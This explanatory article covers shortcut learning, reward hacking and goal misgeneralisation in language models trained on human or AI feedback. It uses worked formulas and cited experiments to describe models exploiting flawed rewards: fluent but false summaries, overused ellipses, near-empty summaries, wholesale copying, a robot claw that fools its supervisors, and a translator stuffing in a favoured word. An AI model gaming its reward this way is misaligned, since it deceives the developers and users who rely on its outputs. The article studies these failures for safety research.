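# Shortcut learning and proxy objectives in language models trained on feedback

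## Training a language model on feedback, and what a proxy is

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning system learns a rule that works well on its training data but poorly elsewhere, because the rule depends on something other than the task. This can happen when developers train a language model on feedback, which means judgements of the model's outputs by people or other models, usually a choice of the better of two. The developers may want the model to summarise documents faithfully and briefly, for example, but they train it on approval, which evaluators can also give to fluent prose, longer answers or a confident tone. A proxy is a feature or goal of this sort, which accompanies success in training but is not the intended task. A proxy is called a proxy objective if the trained model's behaviour consistently advances it, even when this makes the model worse at the intended task.

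A language model first learns to predict the next word of human-written text. Developers turned to feedback because this older objective fits many tasks badly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym. ROUGE, the usual automatic measure of summaries, counts words shared with a reference summary and is only a rough guide to quality. The team at OpenAI therefore trained a summariser on people's choices between summaries.

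### The Reddit summariser

The data came from about three million Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, marked "TL;DR". The researchers kept 123,169 posts, all with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads and writes), partly to limit the effect of length on judgements of quality. They defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary, and the task as writing the best summary possible in fewer than 48 tokens. They ran the feedback experiments on models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Each model had already learned to predict text in general and then to imitate the Reddit summaries. Three steps followed, which developers can repeat.

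The researchers first collected comparisons between summaries. For each post, they took summaries from several sources, including the current model, the initial model and the original poster, and a labeller picked the better of two. OpenAI reports that it paid about 80 contractors by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they judged. The published dataset holds 64,832 comparisons. On a sample of them, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so much of the disagreement seems to come from the task itself rather than from careless labelling.

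Next they trained a reward model, a network that reads a post and a summary and returns a score. Training adjusts it to minimise this loss:

$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -E_{(x,\,y_0,\,y_1,\,i)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_{1-i})\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the post, and $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two summaries. The index $i$ is 0 or 1 and marks the labeller's choice, so $y_i$ is the preferred summary and $y_{1-i}$ is the rejected one. $D$ is the set of all judgements, and $E$ is the average over it. The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives a summary $y$ of the post the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the two scores into the predicted probability that the labeller prefers $y_i$. The logarithm and the minus sign make the loss small when that probability is high.

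Suppose, for example, that the preferred summary scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is about 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. If the labeller had chosen the other summary, the loss would be about 1.31, and training would push the scores towards the opposite order. The formula doesn't include the labeller's reason, so any property of the text that helps to predict the choice lowers the loss. This includes spurious features, which predict approval in the data without making the output better.

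In the last step the language model becomes the policy, the model that training pushes towards high-scoring outputs. It writes a summary, receives one reward for the whole text, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, makes well-rewarded outputs more probable. The reward is

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

The first term is the reward model's score. In the second, $\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\phi$, gives to summary $y$ of post $x$, and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gave it. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the starting model. If $\beta$ were 0.05, for example, a summary 100 times more probable under the policy than under the starting model would lose about 0.23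 points of reward. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the second term is called a KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps the summaries close to those the reward model was trained on. If the penalty is too weak, the result is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after quality has begun to fall.

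Training on feedback improved the summaries. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the original posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. A model can therefore learn a proxy even when training improves its outputs overall.

Developers now use several variants of this training process. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys pipelines in which AI judges replace people and others in which automatic checkers, such as unit tests, supply the reward. It also covers methods such as direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that the training signal in all of these is a simplified stand-in for what the developers want.

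### Shortcuts in classifiers and in generated text

The standard definition of a shortcut comes from work on classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging test conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have classified the pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by location, and it learned location. Testing it on new pictures with the same arrangement could not reveal this, because all three rules give the right answer there. When the researchers moved the objects, the network's accuracy fell to chance.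 Text classifiers also learn shortcuts. On a dataset of written arguments, the language model BERT could beat chance by detecting the word "not".

The definition of a shortcut needs some adapting for a summariser, which has no fixed set of labels to choose from. It applies almost unchanged to the reward model, which in effect picks the better of two summaries. The rule "the more fluent summary wins" might do well on held-out comparisons and fail on pairs where the fluent summary is false. For the policy, the rule governs which text to write. A policy could get high scores by writing fluent sentences about the subject of the post, and the habit would go unnoticed as long as such sentences were mostly true.

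A policy also differs from a classifier in that it writes its own training examples, while the classifier's training pictures stay the same throughout. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model tends to be inaccurate on unfamiliar outputs, which are the ones the policy will learn to produce. The reward model's shortcut can therefore stop working partway through training, even if the posts stay the same.

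The running example is a summariser that earns reward for fluent text whether or not the text matches its source. In an invented post, a woman says she lent her brother money, has not been repaid, and wonders whether to raise the matter before his wedding. One summary reads "Lent brother money, not repaid, wedding soon, ask now?" Another reads "I still owe my brother money and his wedding is coming up. How should I apologise?" The second is better English but reverses who owes the money. In their final evaluation, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate the two qualities separately, as coherence (how easy the summary is to read on its own) and accuracy (whether the post supports the summary's statements).

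A model that has learned only fluency is a teaching example. The documented proxies are narrower: copying from the source, length, extreme brevity, a confident tone and verbal tics. A case similar to the teaching example does appear in tests of reward models. *HARVE* (2026), a paper on making reward models more robust, includes fluent but factually wrong responses in its taxonomy of reward hacking, under the heading of polish that masks errors.

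### Three places where a proxy can enter

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of feedback training by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy, and proxies can be sorted the same way.

The judges may themselves reward the proxy. A labeller who skims the post may honestly prefer the smoother summary even when it does the task worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites the example of a policy that was supposed to learn from human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, and the supervisors approved. OpenAI reports that labellers tended to prefer longer summaries from its Reddit summariser, and that the models converged on the longest length allowed. Correcting for length reduced the preference for the larger model's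 summaries over the human-written ones from 70% to 65%. Favouring longer summaries is arguably not a fault, since they can cover more of the post.

A reward model may learn a proxy even when every judgement it is trained on is sound. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed this in simulated robot tasks. They generated the preference labels from a known true reward, so mistaken judgements could not be the cause, and trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons. In a task where a robot feeds a patient, the learned reward picked the right member of 97.6% of unseen pairs. Robots trained on it succeeded in 60% of attempts, against 99% for robots trained on the true reward. In most of the training examples the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model had learned to use the signed difference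 between their positions instead of the distance. Moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head therefore raised the score. In a scratching task the accuracy was 92.8% and the success rate about 1%. Because these were robot tasks, the results are weak evidence of how often the same thing happens with text, but they do show that high accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't prove that a reward model is sound.

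Finally, the policy may generalise wrongly even from a reward that was always correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin. In training, collecting the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to head for the end. A summariser could make a similar mistake if its training posts were all so simple that a fluent summary was nearly always accurate. It might then write a fluent but false summary of a long report with conflicting figures, even though no false summary had ever earned it a high reward.

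*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case of the problem in Gopher, a language model, without any reward training. The researchers showed Gopher ten worked arithmetic examples, each with two unknowns whose values it had to ask for. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

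Research on AI safety has two names for these failures. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use reward hacking for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. (By "proxy" they mean a whole reward function, such as a score that counts fluency.) They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

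$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected total rewards under each function. Suppose that a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth one point each, but a robot's reward counts only the attic. The robot's reward then ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, and the true reward ranks them the other way round.

The condition is easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies that may act at random, a pair of reward functions fails to meet it only if one of them is constant. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not determine whether the policy that training produces is good. For the summariser, the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) is more useful. It defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's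 behaviour, and hacking as optimisation that breaks this correlation and leaves the true reward lower than at the start. For example, fluency could correlate well with quality among the starting model's summaries but stop doing so after long training towards fluency.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which a model in a new setting can still do the intended task, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. If a summariser can no longer summarise at all, its failure is not goal misgeneralisation. The definition does not require the model to represent the goal internally or to desire anything.

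A proxy that comes from the judges or the reward model leads to reward hacking, because the score is wrong and the policy exploits it. A proxy that arises in the policy under a correct score is goal misgeneralisation. Tien and colleagues make the same distinction between their work on robots and that of Shah and colleagues, although the reward model's error is also a failure to generalise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the contrast as one between an incorrect specification and an underspecified one, and gives an example that combines them.

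Other papers use "reward hacking" more loosely. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among its synonyms and closely related terms, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) counts four mechanisms as reward hacking, one of which is exploiting a learned reward.

In real cases, a model's output alone may not show whether the feedback was faulty or the model generalised wrongly from it. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but when asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suspect that the model had met few harmful questions in training and had generalised "give an informative answer" too far. But the labellers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have approved the advice, in which case the feedback was at fault.

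### A different test and repair for each place

The distinction matters because a developer who sees only the bad summaries does not yet know what to change.

| Where the proxy enters | What has happened in the fluent summariser | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Labellers pick the smoother summary over the accurate one | Careful readers check a sample of choices against the posts | Change the instructions, the time allowed or the judges, and collect new labels |
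| Reward model | Labellers chose well, but the score follows fluency | Vary accuracy and fluency separately and compare the scores | Add comparisons in which the clumsy summary is the accurate one, and retrain |
| Policy | Scores were right in training, but the model writes smooth errors on new documents | Run the model on documents where fluency and accuracy come apart | Train on a wider range of documents |

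Fixing the wrong part of training can be useless or make the problem worse. More labels from the same hurried judges would train the reward model to match their preference for fluency more closely. A wider range of documents helps little if fluency still raises the score on every one of them. More varied training data can work very well when the reward is sound. Shah and colleagues trained a game agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not.

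*Pop quiz*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise gives a better feedback process as the remedy for bad feedback and more varied training data as the remedy for bad generalisation. It also warns that many failures involve both problems. If the feedback would have been wrong only on inputs that never came up in training, correcting it would not change the trained model.

Casper and colleagues observe that developers usually evaluate a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people to rate the results, so human approval is both the training signal and the test. If the labellers favour fluent falsehoods, a summariser that produces them will still pass the evaluation.

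## How a simpler feature comes to be learned in place of the task

A model can learn a proxy instead of the task when the proxy is easier to detect or produce and predicts approval nearly as well as task success does. A small invented dataset shows how similar the two can be as predictors of approval.

### An example with 1,000 pairs

Suppose labellers compare 1,000 pairs of summaries (the numbers are invented). In 800 pairs, the more fluent summary is also more faithful, and labellers pick it in 760 (95%). In the other 200, the more fluent summary is less faithful. Labellers pick the more faithful summary in 120 of these (60%) and the more fluent one in 80.

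A reward model that always scores the more faithful summary higher agrees with the labellers on 88% of the 1,000 pairs, while one that always scores the more fluent summary higher agrees on 84%. The difference is small enough to miss in a test set of 200 such pairs, because the two rules would disagree on only about 40 of them, and the fluency rule would match or beat the faithfulness rule by chance about one time in eight.

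If the labellers were more hurried and picked the faithful summary in only half of the 200 conflicting pairs, both rules would score 86%. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would not favour either rule. If the labellers picked the faithful summary in fewer than half of the conflicting pairs, fluency would predict their choices better than faithfulness.

A reward model can also use both features. Suppose it adds $a$ points to the score of the more faithful summary in a pair and $b$ points to the score of the more fluent one. The loss is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match how often labellers choose each summary. This requires $a+b=\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx 2.94$ when the features agree and $a-b=\ln(0.60/0.40)\approx 0.41$ when they conflict, so $a\approx 1.67$ and $b\approx 1.27$. This reward model still prefers the faithful summary when the features conflict, but by only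 0.41 points.

A reward model can learn to favour fluency even when the labellers ignore it. Suppose they pick the more faithful summary 95% of the time across all 1,000 pairs. A perfect faithfulness rule would agree with them on 95% of pairs, and the fluency rule on 77%. But judging faithfulness requires comparing each statement with the post, whereas fluency is visible in the summary alone. If the reward model's check for faithfulness identifies the right summary only 80% of the time, it also agrees with the labellers on 77% of pairs, so fluency predicts their choices equally well. If the two make unrelated errors, the reward model predicts best by combining them.

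### When preference training gives weight to a spurious feature

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) give a general account of this process by analysing direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. In their simplified policy, the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant. Some features determine the response's quality, and the rest are spurious. Training depends on the difference in each feature between the preferred response and the rejected one.

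At the start of training, each feature's weight moves in proportion to its average difference. If preferred summaries are more fluent on average, fluency gains weight from the first step. Later steps could still remove that weight, so the researchers also work out where training settles. With one quality feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$, their solution reduces to

$$\tilde\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s-\Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

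Here $\tilde\theta_s$ is the weight that training adds to the spurious feature, and $\beta$ sets the pull towards the starting model. $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are the averages of how much more of each feature the preferred responses have. The $\Sigma$ terms are averages of products of these differences, so $\Sigma_{cs}$ measures how much the two features vary together.

In the formula, spurious learning has two causes. One is mean spurious bias ($\mu_s \neq 0$), in which preferred responses have more of the feature on average. The other is correlation leakage ($\Sigma_{cs} \neq 0$), in which a feature correlated with quality gets some of the weight that belongs to quality. Moya and colleagues prove that if either is present, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning it is zero only if the terms happen to cancel. More data from the same source doesn't remove the weight, because the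 averages stay the same.

The invented pairs show why the exception matters. Each difference counts as +1 if the preferred summary is better on that feature and −1 if it is worse. With the original labels, $\mu_c=0.76$, $\mu_s=0.68$ and $\Sigma_{cs}=0.6$. The numerator is $0.68-0.6\times0.76\approx0.22$, so fluency gets weight. If labellers pick the faithful summary 95% of the time in every pair, the numerator is $0.54-0.6\times0.90=0$. Preferred summaries are still more fluent on average, but faithfulness accounts for all of that difference. If the model trained with these labels can detect faithfulness only 80% of the time, the numerator is about 0.35 and fluency gets weight again.

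A feature gains weight when it helps to predict the labels beyond what the model's own measure of quality already predicts. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post on the same work, therefore overstates the effect when it says that DPO and RLHF make AI systems care about every feature that correlates with true value. The condition is probably common, though, because models rarely measure quality perfectly.

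The formula also assumes that the differences in score are small, as they are early in training. Moya and colleagues report that the same mechanisms appear in neural networks and language models, where this assumption may not hold. As a remedy, they propose adding pairs of equally good responses that differ in the spurious feature.

### Three routes to a wrong reward

Several years before this theory, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trained policies on such a reward in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. They identified three ways a bad pattern can come to earn a high score: systematic labelling errors, naturally occurring correlations in the data, and outputs the data never covered. They used small specialised models, and for each of the three they built a version of Sudoku in which they could check every output. The model received the first 36 to 80 cells of a grid and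 wrote the rest, and the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the completed grid was valid.

To study labelling errors, the researchers trained the classifier on a million grids, including 500 invalid ones labelled as valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The classifier reached 99.3% accuracy on held-out grids, but it also accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers gave it. They could not have detected this problem from the held-out accuracy, because the held-out grids came from the same data and had the same wrong labels.

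A generator trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid completed 74.7% of its grids correctly. When a generator was trained on the classifier's score instead, about 85% of its grids soon ended in 7. Its average reward rose above 0.8, but the share of its grids that were valid stayed below 15% throughout training.

A correlation can mislead the reward model even when every label is correct. In another version, 99.9% of the invalid grids repeated a number among their last nine cells. The classifier was 99.9% accurate on held-out data, and it could have come close to that accuracy by checking only those cells. Early in training, most of the generator's outputs had no repeats in those cells. These outputs received an average reward of about 0.98, but 92.8% of them were invalid.

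The same thing happened with real text. Pang and colleagues used Chinese-to-English translations in which experts had marked the errors, and trained a model to score each word by how likely it was to be correct. Experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as correct. When a translator was trained to raise these scores, the share of its translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. Its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for a translator trained by imitation. A KL penalty during training did not prevent this.

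In another run the translator began to overuse the word "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the words in the annotated data but was correct about 95% of the time. It wrote, for example, that countries had been able to "conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". A developer would be unlikely to list this word in advance. Pang and colleagues suspected that if they suppressed such words, the model would overuse others.

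To test outputs that the training data never covered, the researchers trained a classifier only on grids ending in 1. It wrongly accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids with that ending and 659 of 1,000 invalid grids with other endings. A generator trained using this classifier to supply its reward again earned rewards above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

The real example of this route is AgreeSum, a task in which a summary must be faithful to every article in a group. The reward was a faithfulness classifier with 79% accuracy. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, so the data did not determine how it should score shorter ones. After the model was trained on this reward, more than 90% of its summaries had at most two tokens. In a sense the classifier was right, since a nearly empty summary contains little that could be false. This is roughly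 the reverse of the fluent summariser, because the reward covered only faithfulness and the model neglected the rest of the task.

The reward itself is wrong in all three routes, so these are cases of reward hacking rather than goal misgeneralisation. They do not show how common reward hacking is. Pang and colleagues aimed to show that the problem exists, and in the Sudoku experiments they generally chose the KL penalty that gave the highest reward, which may have encouraged reward hacking.

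### How training amplifies a small bonus

Only 0.1% of the reference solutions in the first Sudoku experiment ended in 7. The training objective helps explain how such a rare pattern can become dominant.

For a single post, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability of writing summary $y$, $\pi(y)$ the policy's probability, and $r(y)$ the reward model's score. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, training tries to maximise

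$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$. If we put this into the objective, the terms in $\pi_0$ cancel and leave

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

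The first term does not depend on the policy. The sum is the KL divergence from $\pi^*$, which is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the starting probabilities multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescaled.

DPO uses the same relation in reverse. It treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed reference model (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026, *Selective Tie Learning*). DPO therefore does not avoid the amplification, even though it has no separate reward model.

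Now suppose that the reward model adds a constant bonus $\delta$ to any summary with a certain feature, such as a favourite phrase. Suppose too that in the starting model's outputs the rest of the reward is independent of the feature. Adding up the probabilities of summaries with and without the feature gives

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{\delta/\beta}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

where $p_0$ is the feature's share of outputs before training and $p^*$ its share under the best policy. The odds grow by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If the feature starts in 1% of outputs, its odds are 1 to 99. With $\delta/\beta=5$ the factor is about 148, so the odds become about 1.5 to 1 and the share about 60%.

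| Share before training | $\delta/\beta=1$ | $\delta/\beta=3$ | $\delta/\beta=5$ | $\delta/\beta=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 13% | 75% |
| 1% | 3% | 17% | 60% | 97% |
| 10% | 23% | 69% | 94% | 99.7% |

The bonus can be small. A bonus of 0.25 points corresponds to a predicted preference of only 56% for a summary with the feature over an otherwise equal one without it. But with $\beta=0.05$, the value in the earlier example of the KL penalty, this bonus gives $\delta/\beta=5$, so a slight preference in the reward model can become the policy's usual behaviour.

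Real cases will depart from the formula. If the feature also makes the summary worse in ways the reward model detects, the drop in reward offsets part of the bonus. A feature the starting model never produces stays absent. Training may also stop well before it reaches the best policy.

The formula also gives the rate at which the share changes as the KL penalty is relaxed. With $\lambda=1/\beta$, $dp^*/d\lambda=\delta\,p^*(1-p^*)$. The share grows about 25 times faster at 50% than at 1%, so a proxy can look harmless in early samples and then spread quickly. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* similarly examines "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the starting model affects what reinforcement learning (RL) strengthens.

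Some evidence from inside language models suggests that training mostly works with what the model has already learned. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that the internal changes from reinforcement learning (RL) are small, gradual and concentrated in formatting features in the network's late layers. Adjusting those features directly recovered about 80% of the gain from RL. The paper also notes that researchers disagree about whether RL can add new abilities.

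### A few hundred biased comparisons

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) planted a proxy in preference data and traced its effects through to the policy. They started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI judgements, and removed every pair in which a response contained one of the formatting patterns under study, which left 71,600 pairs. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred response had bold text or a list and the rejected one did not, and trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, an open language model.

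Without added list pairs in its training data, the reward model scored responses with lists higher than responses without them 51% of the time. Adding list pairs equal to 0.14% of the data, about 100 comparisons, raised this to 71.5%. At 0.7%, about 500 comparisons, it was 77.5%. Adding the same amount of bold-text pairs raised the rate for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

The reward models' bias carried over to the responses. Zhang and colleagues first used best-of-n sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With a reward model biased towards both bold text and lists, the share of chosen responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as the number of draws grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. DPO training increased the use of both formats further. This happened even with the reward model trained only on the filtered data, so removing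 every example of a format did not make the reward neutral towards it.

The bias grew most when the researchers trained in rounds, with the policy writing new responses each time and the reward model scoring them. After a single round on about 20,000 prompts, the policy was roughly as biased as one trained on about 60,000 in one go, and later rounds increased the bias further. The number of training examples therefore matters less than the opportunity to keep generating new responses for the same flawed reward model to score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that policies exploit formatting because it is easier to change than quality.

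### Why some traits spread further than others

A policy usually has many features that could earn it a bonus. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) examines which training pressures make some traits more common during RL. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring those pressures, and tests it on several training pipelines and models. Such measurements could replace arguments about whether a trait "should" spread.

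*Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely. A reward-seeking model reasons about how to get reward instead of simply behaving in ways that earn it. In the toy model, such reasoning could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training was diverse enough.

Reasoning about reward can increase reward in any task, while many other habits increase it only in some. This suggests that training on varied tasks helps against some proxies more than others. The word "conduct" might earn extra reward in one translation task and nothing elsewhere, so other tasks would dilute its advantage. But smooth prose, the fluent summariser's proxy, could earn extra reward in summaries, letters and answers. If the judges of all these tasks overrate fluency, adding tasks gives the policy more chances to learn this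 proxy.

### Do models always prefer the simplest feature?

People often explain shortcuts by saying that a model learns the simplest feature that works, and there is good reason to expect it to learn simple features first. In preference training, the gradient from each pair is scaled by one minus the probability that the model already gives to the labeller's choice. This factor starts at about 0.5. Suppose the model quickly learns fluency and comes to favour the right summary by 3 points in the 800 pairs where fluency and faithfulness agree. The factor for each of those pairs then falls to about 0.05, so they do little to teach the model faithfulness. Researchers call this gradient starvation.

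*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) finds a similar order in RL. Its theory predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret (a large shortfall from the best possible reward) to complex policies with low regret. In a simple grid world, the agent's regret fell in sudden steps while a measure of its complexity rose.

That result is also a reason not to say "always". The model learned the simple policy first, then replaced it with a more complex one because the complex one earned more reward. A summariser has no such incentive to change if its reward model scores fluent falsehoods highly. How long a shortcut lasts depends on whether the feedback penalises it, as well as on how simple it is.

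It is also hard to predict which features will be simple for a network to learn. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stars and moons could have counted white pixels, which seems simple, but it learned location instead. Zhang and colleagues found that when they added bold text and lists in equal amounts, the reward model mostly learned the preference for bold, although neither format is obviously simpler. This may be partly because the reward model trained on the filtered data already leaned towards bold.

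In the first Sudoku experiment, the classifier learned a fairly good test of validity rather than a simple rule, but with a serious exception for grids ending in 7. It classified 99.3% of held-out grids correctly, even though many of the invalid grids were small alterations of valid ones. The policy then exploited the exception, since ending a grid in 7 takes one token, while completing it correctly can take dozens. The features a policy can easily produce may therefore differ from those its reward model mainly learned to detect.

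Reward models also learn complex cues. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same type of reward model on 25 random subsets of each of two datasets of human preferences. Each comparison was in 20 of its dataset's 25 subsets, so the researchers could measure how much better a reward model predicted a choice when it had seen that choice in training.

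In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, one of the strongest influences on the reward models was which model had written each response. The reward models learned to associate particular models' styles with approval, and they memorised many cases in which people chose against that pattern. The responses were not labelled by model, so the reward models must have inferred this from the text. Recognising a model by its style is harder than counting words, but it helped predict people's choices in that dataset.

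In the other dataset, the reward models did much worse on unseen choices by people with no more than a secondary education. The researchers found no difference between this group and the rest in their English or the topics they discussed. Nearly everyone in the group had joined in a second wave of recruitment, so the reward models may have learned something about how the dataset was put together. This is an inference from statistical patterns, which are less direct evidence than a planted bias.

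Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the reward models memorised easy comparisons, in which people strongly preferred one response, more than difficult ones. Training encourages this because the loss keeps falling as the preferred response's lead in score grows, from about 0.13 at a lead of 2 points to about 0.02 at 4 points. For PRISM, the researchers had also built the strength of people's preferences into the training objective, which may explain part of the effect there, but the effect appeared in the second dataset too. Most of the experiments used a model with about one billion parameters, and a smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

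On responses they had not seen, the reward models did rely too much on simple cues such as length and compliance with the request. One model can evidently contain both simple and complicated shortcuts, or both a shortcut and a real grasp of the task. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tested a reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect answers written in different styles. It chose the correct answer 87.6% of the time when that answer was longer or more heavily formatted, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when the incorrect answer was longer or more heavily formatted. A model that used only style would have scored close to 100% in the first case and zero in the last. This model used both style and content, which is also what the loss favored in the 1,000-pair example.

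How much a spurious correlation harms a model also depends on the training method and the task. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning on example answers with two preference-based methods, with the spurious correlation in the training data set at either 10% or 90%. Models often, but not always, did worse at 90%. The preference-based methods could be relatively robust in mathematical reasoning, while ordinary fine-tuning did better on complex tasks with a lot of context.

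The simplest proxy is therefore a reasonable first guess at what a model will learn, but simplicity is a poor basis for ruling out other proxies. Pang and colleagues suggested, as future work, studying how easily a policy exploits a feature by comparing the length of the feature's shortest description with the share of the training data that contains it. Until someone can reliably predict which proxy a model will learn, developers have to find out which features predict approval in their own data.

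## Checking what the people giving feedback actually reward

Developers can look for proxies before training a reward model by examining the judgements it will learn from. They write down the intended task, list the properties a hurried judge might use instead, and check which of these predict the judges' choices.

For the Reddit summariser, OpenAI's definition of a good summary can serve as the written description of the task. The list should contain properties that are easier to judge than faithfulness and that developers can measure.

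| Property | How to measure it | Why it may also reflect quality |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Ratings from people who have not seen the post | A clear summary is easier to use |
| Copying | Share of the summary's word pairs that occur in the same order in the post | Copied sentences are usually accurate |
| Length | Logarithm of the ratio of the two summaries' lengths | A longer summary can cover more |
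| Confident tone | Ratings from a separate group of people | A well-supported statement deserves a confident tone |
| Formatting | Counts of bold text, lists and headings | Structure helps readers find information |

Because of the overlaps in the last column, a correlation with approval doesn't prove that the judges made a mistake.

### A summariser that learned to copy

OpenAI ran into this problem a year before its 2020 Reddit summariser. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labellers working through Scale AI read each text and picked the best of four summaries, and the researchers collected 60,000 labels for each dataset. The instructions described a good summary as useful, accurate about the important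 points and understandable on its own, and a bad one as containing information that was not in the text, but they did not mention copying.

After training, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries on 96% of posts and 84% of articles. But they preferred a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

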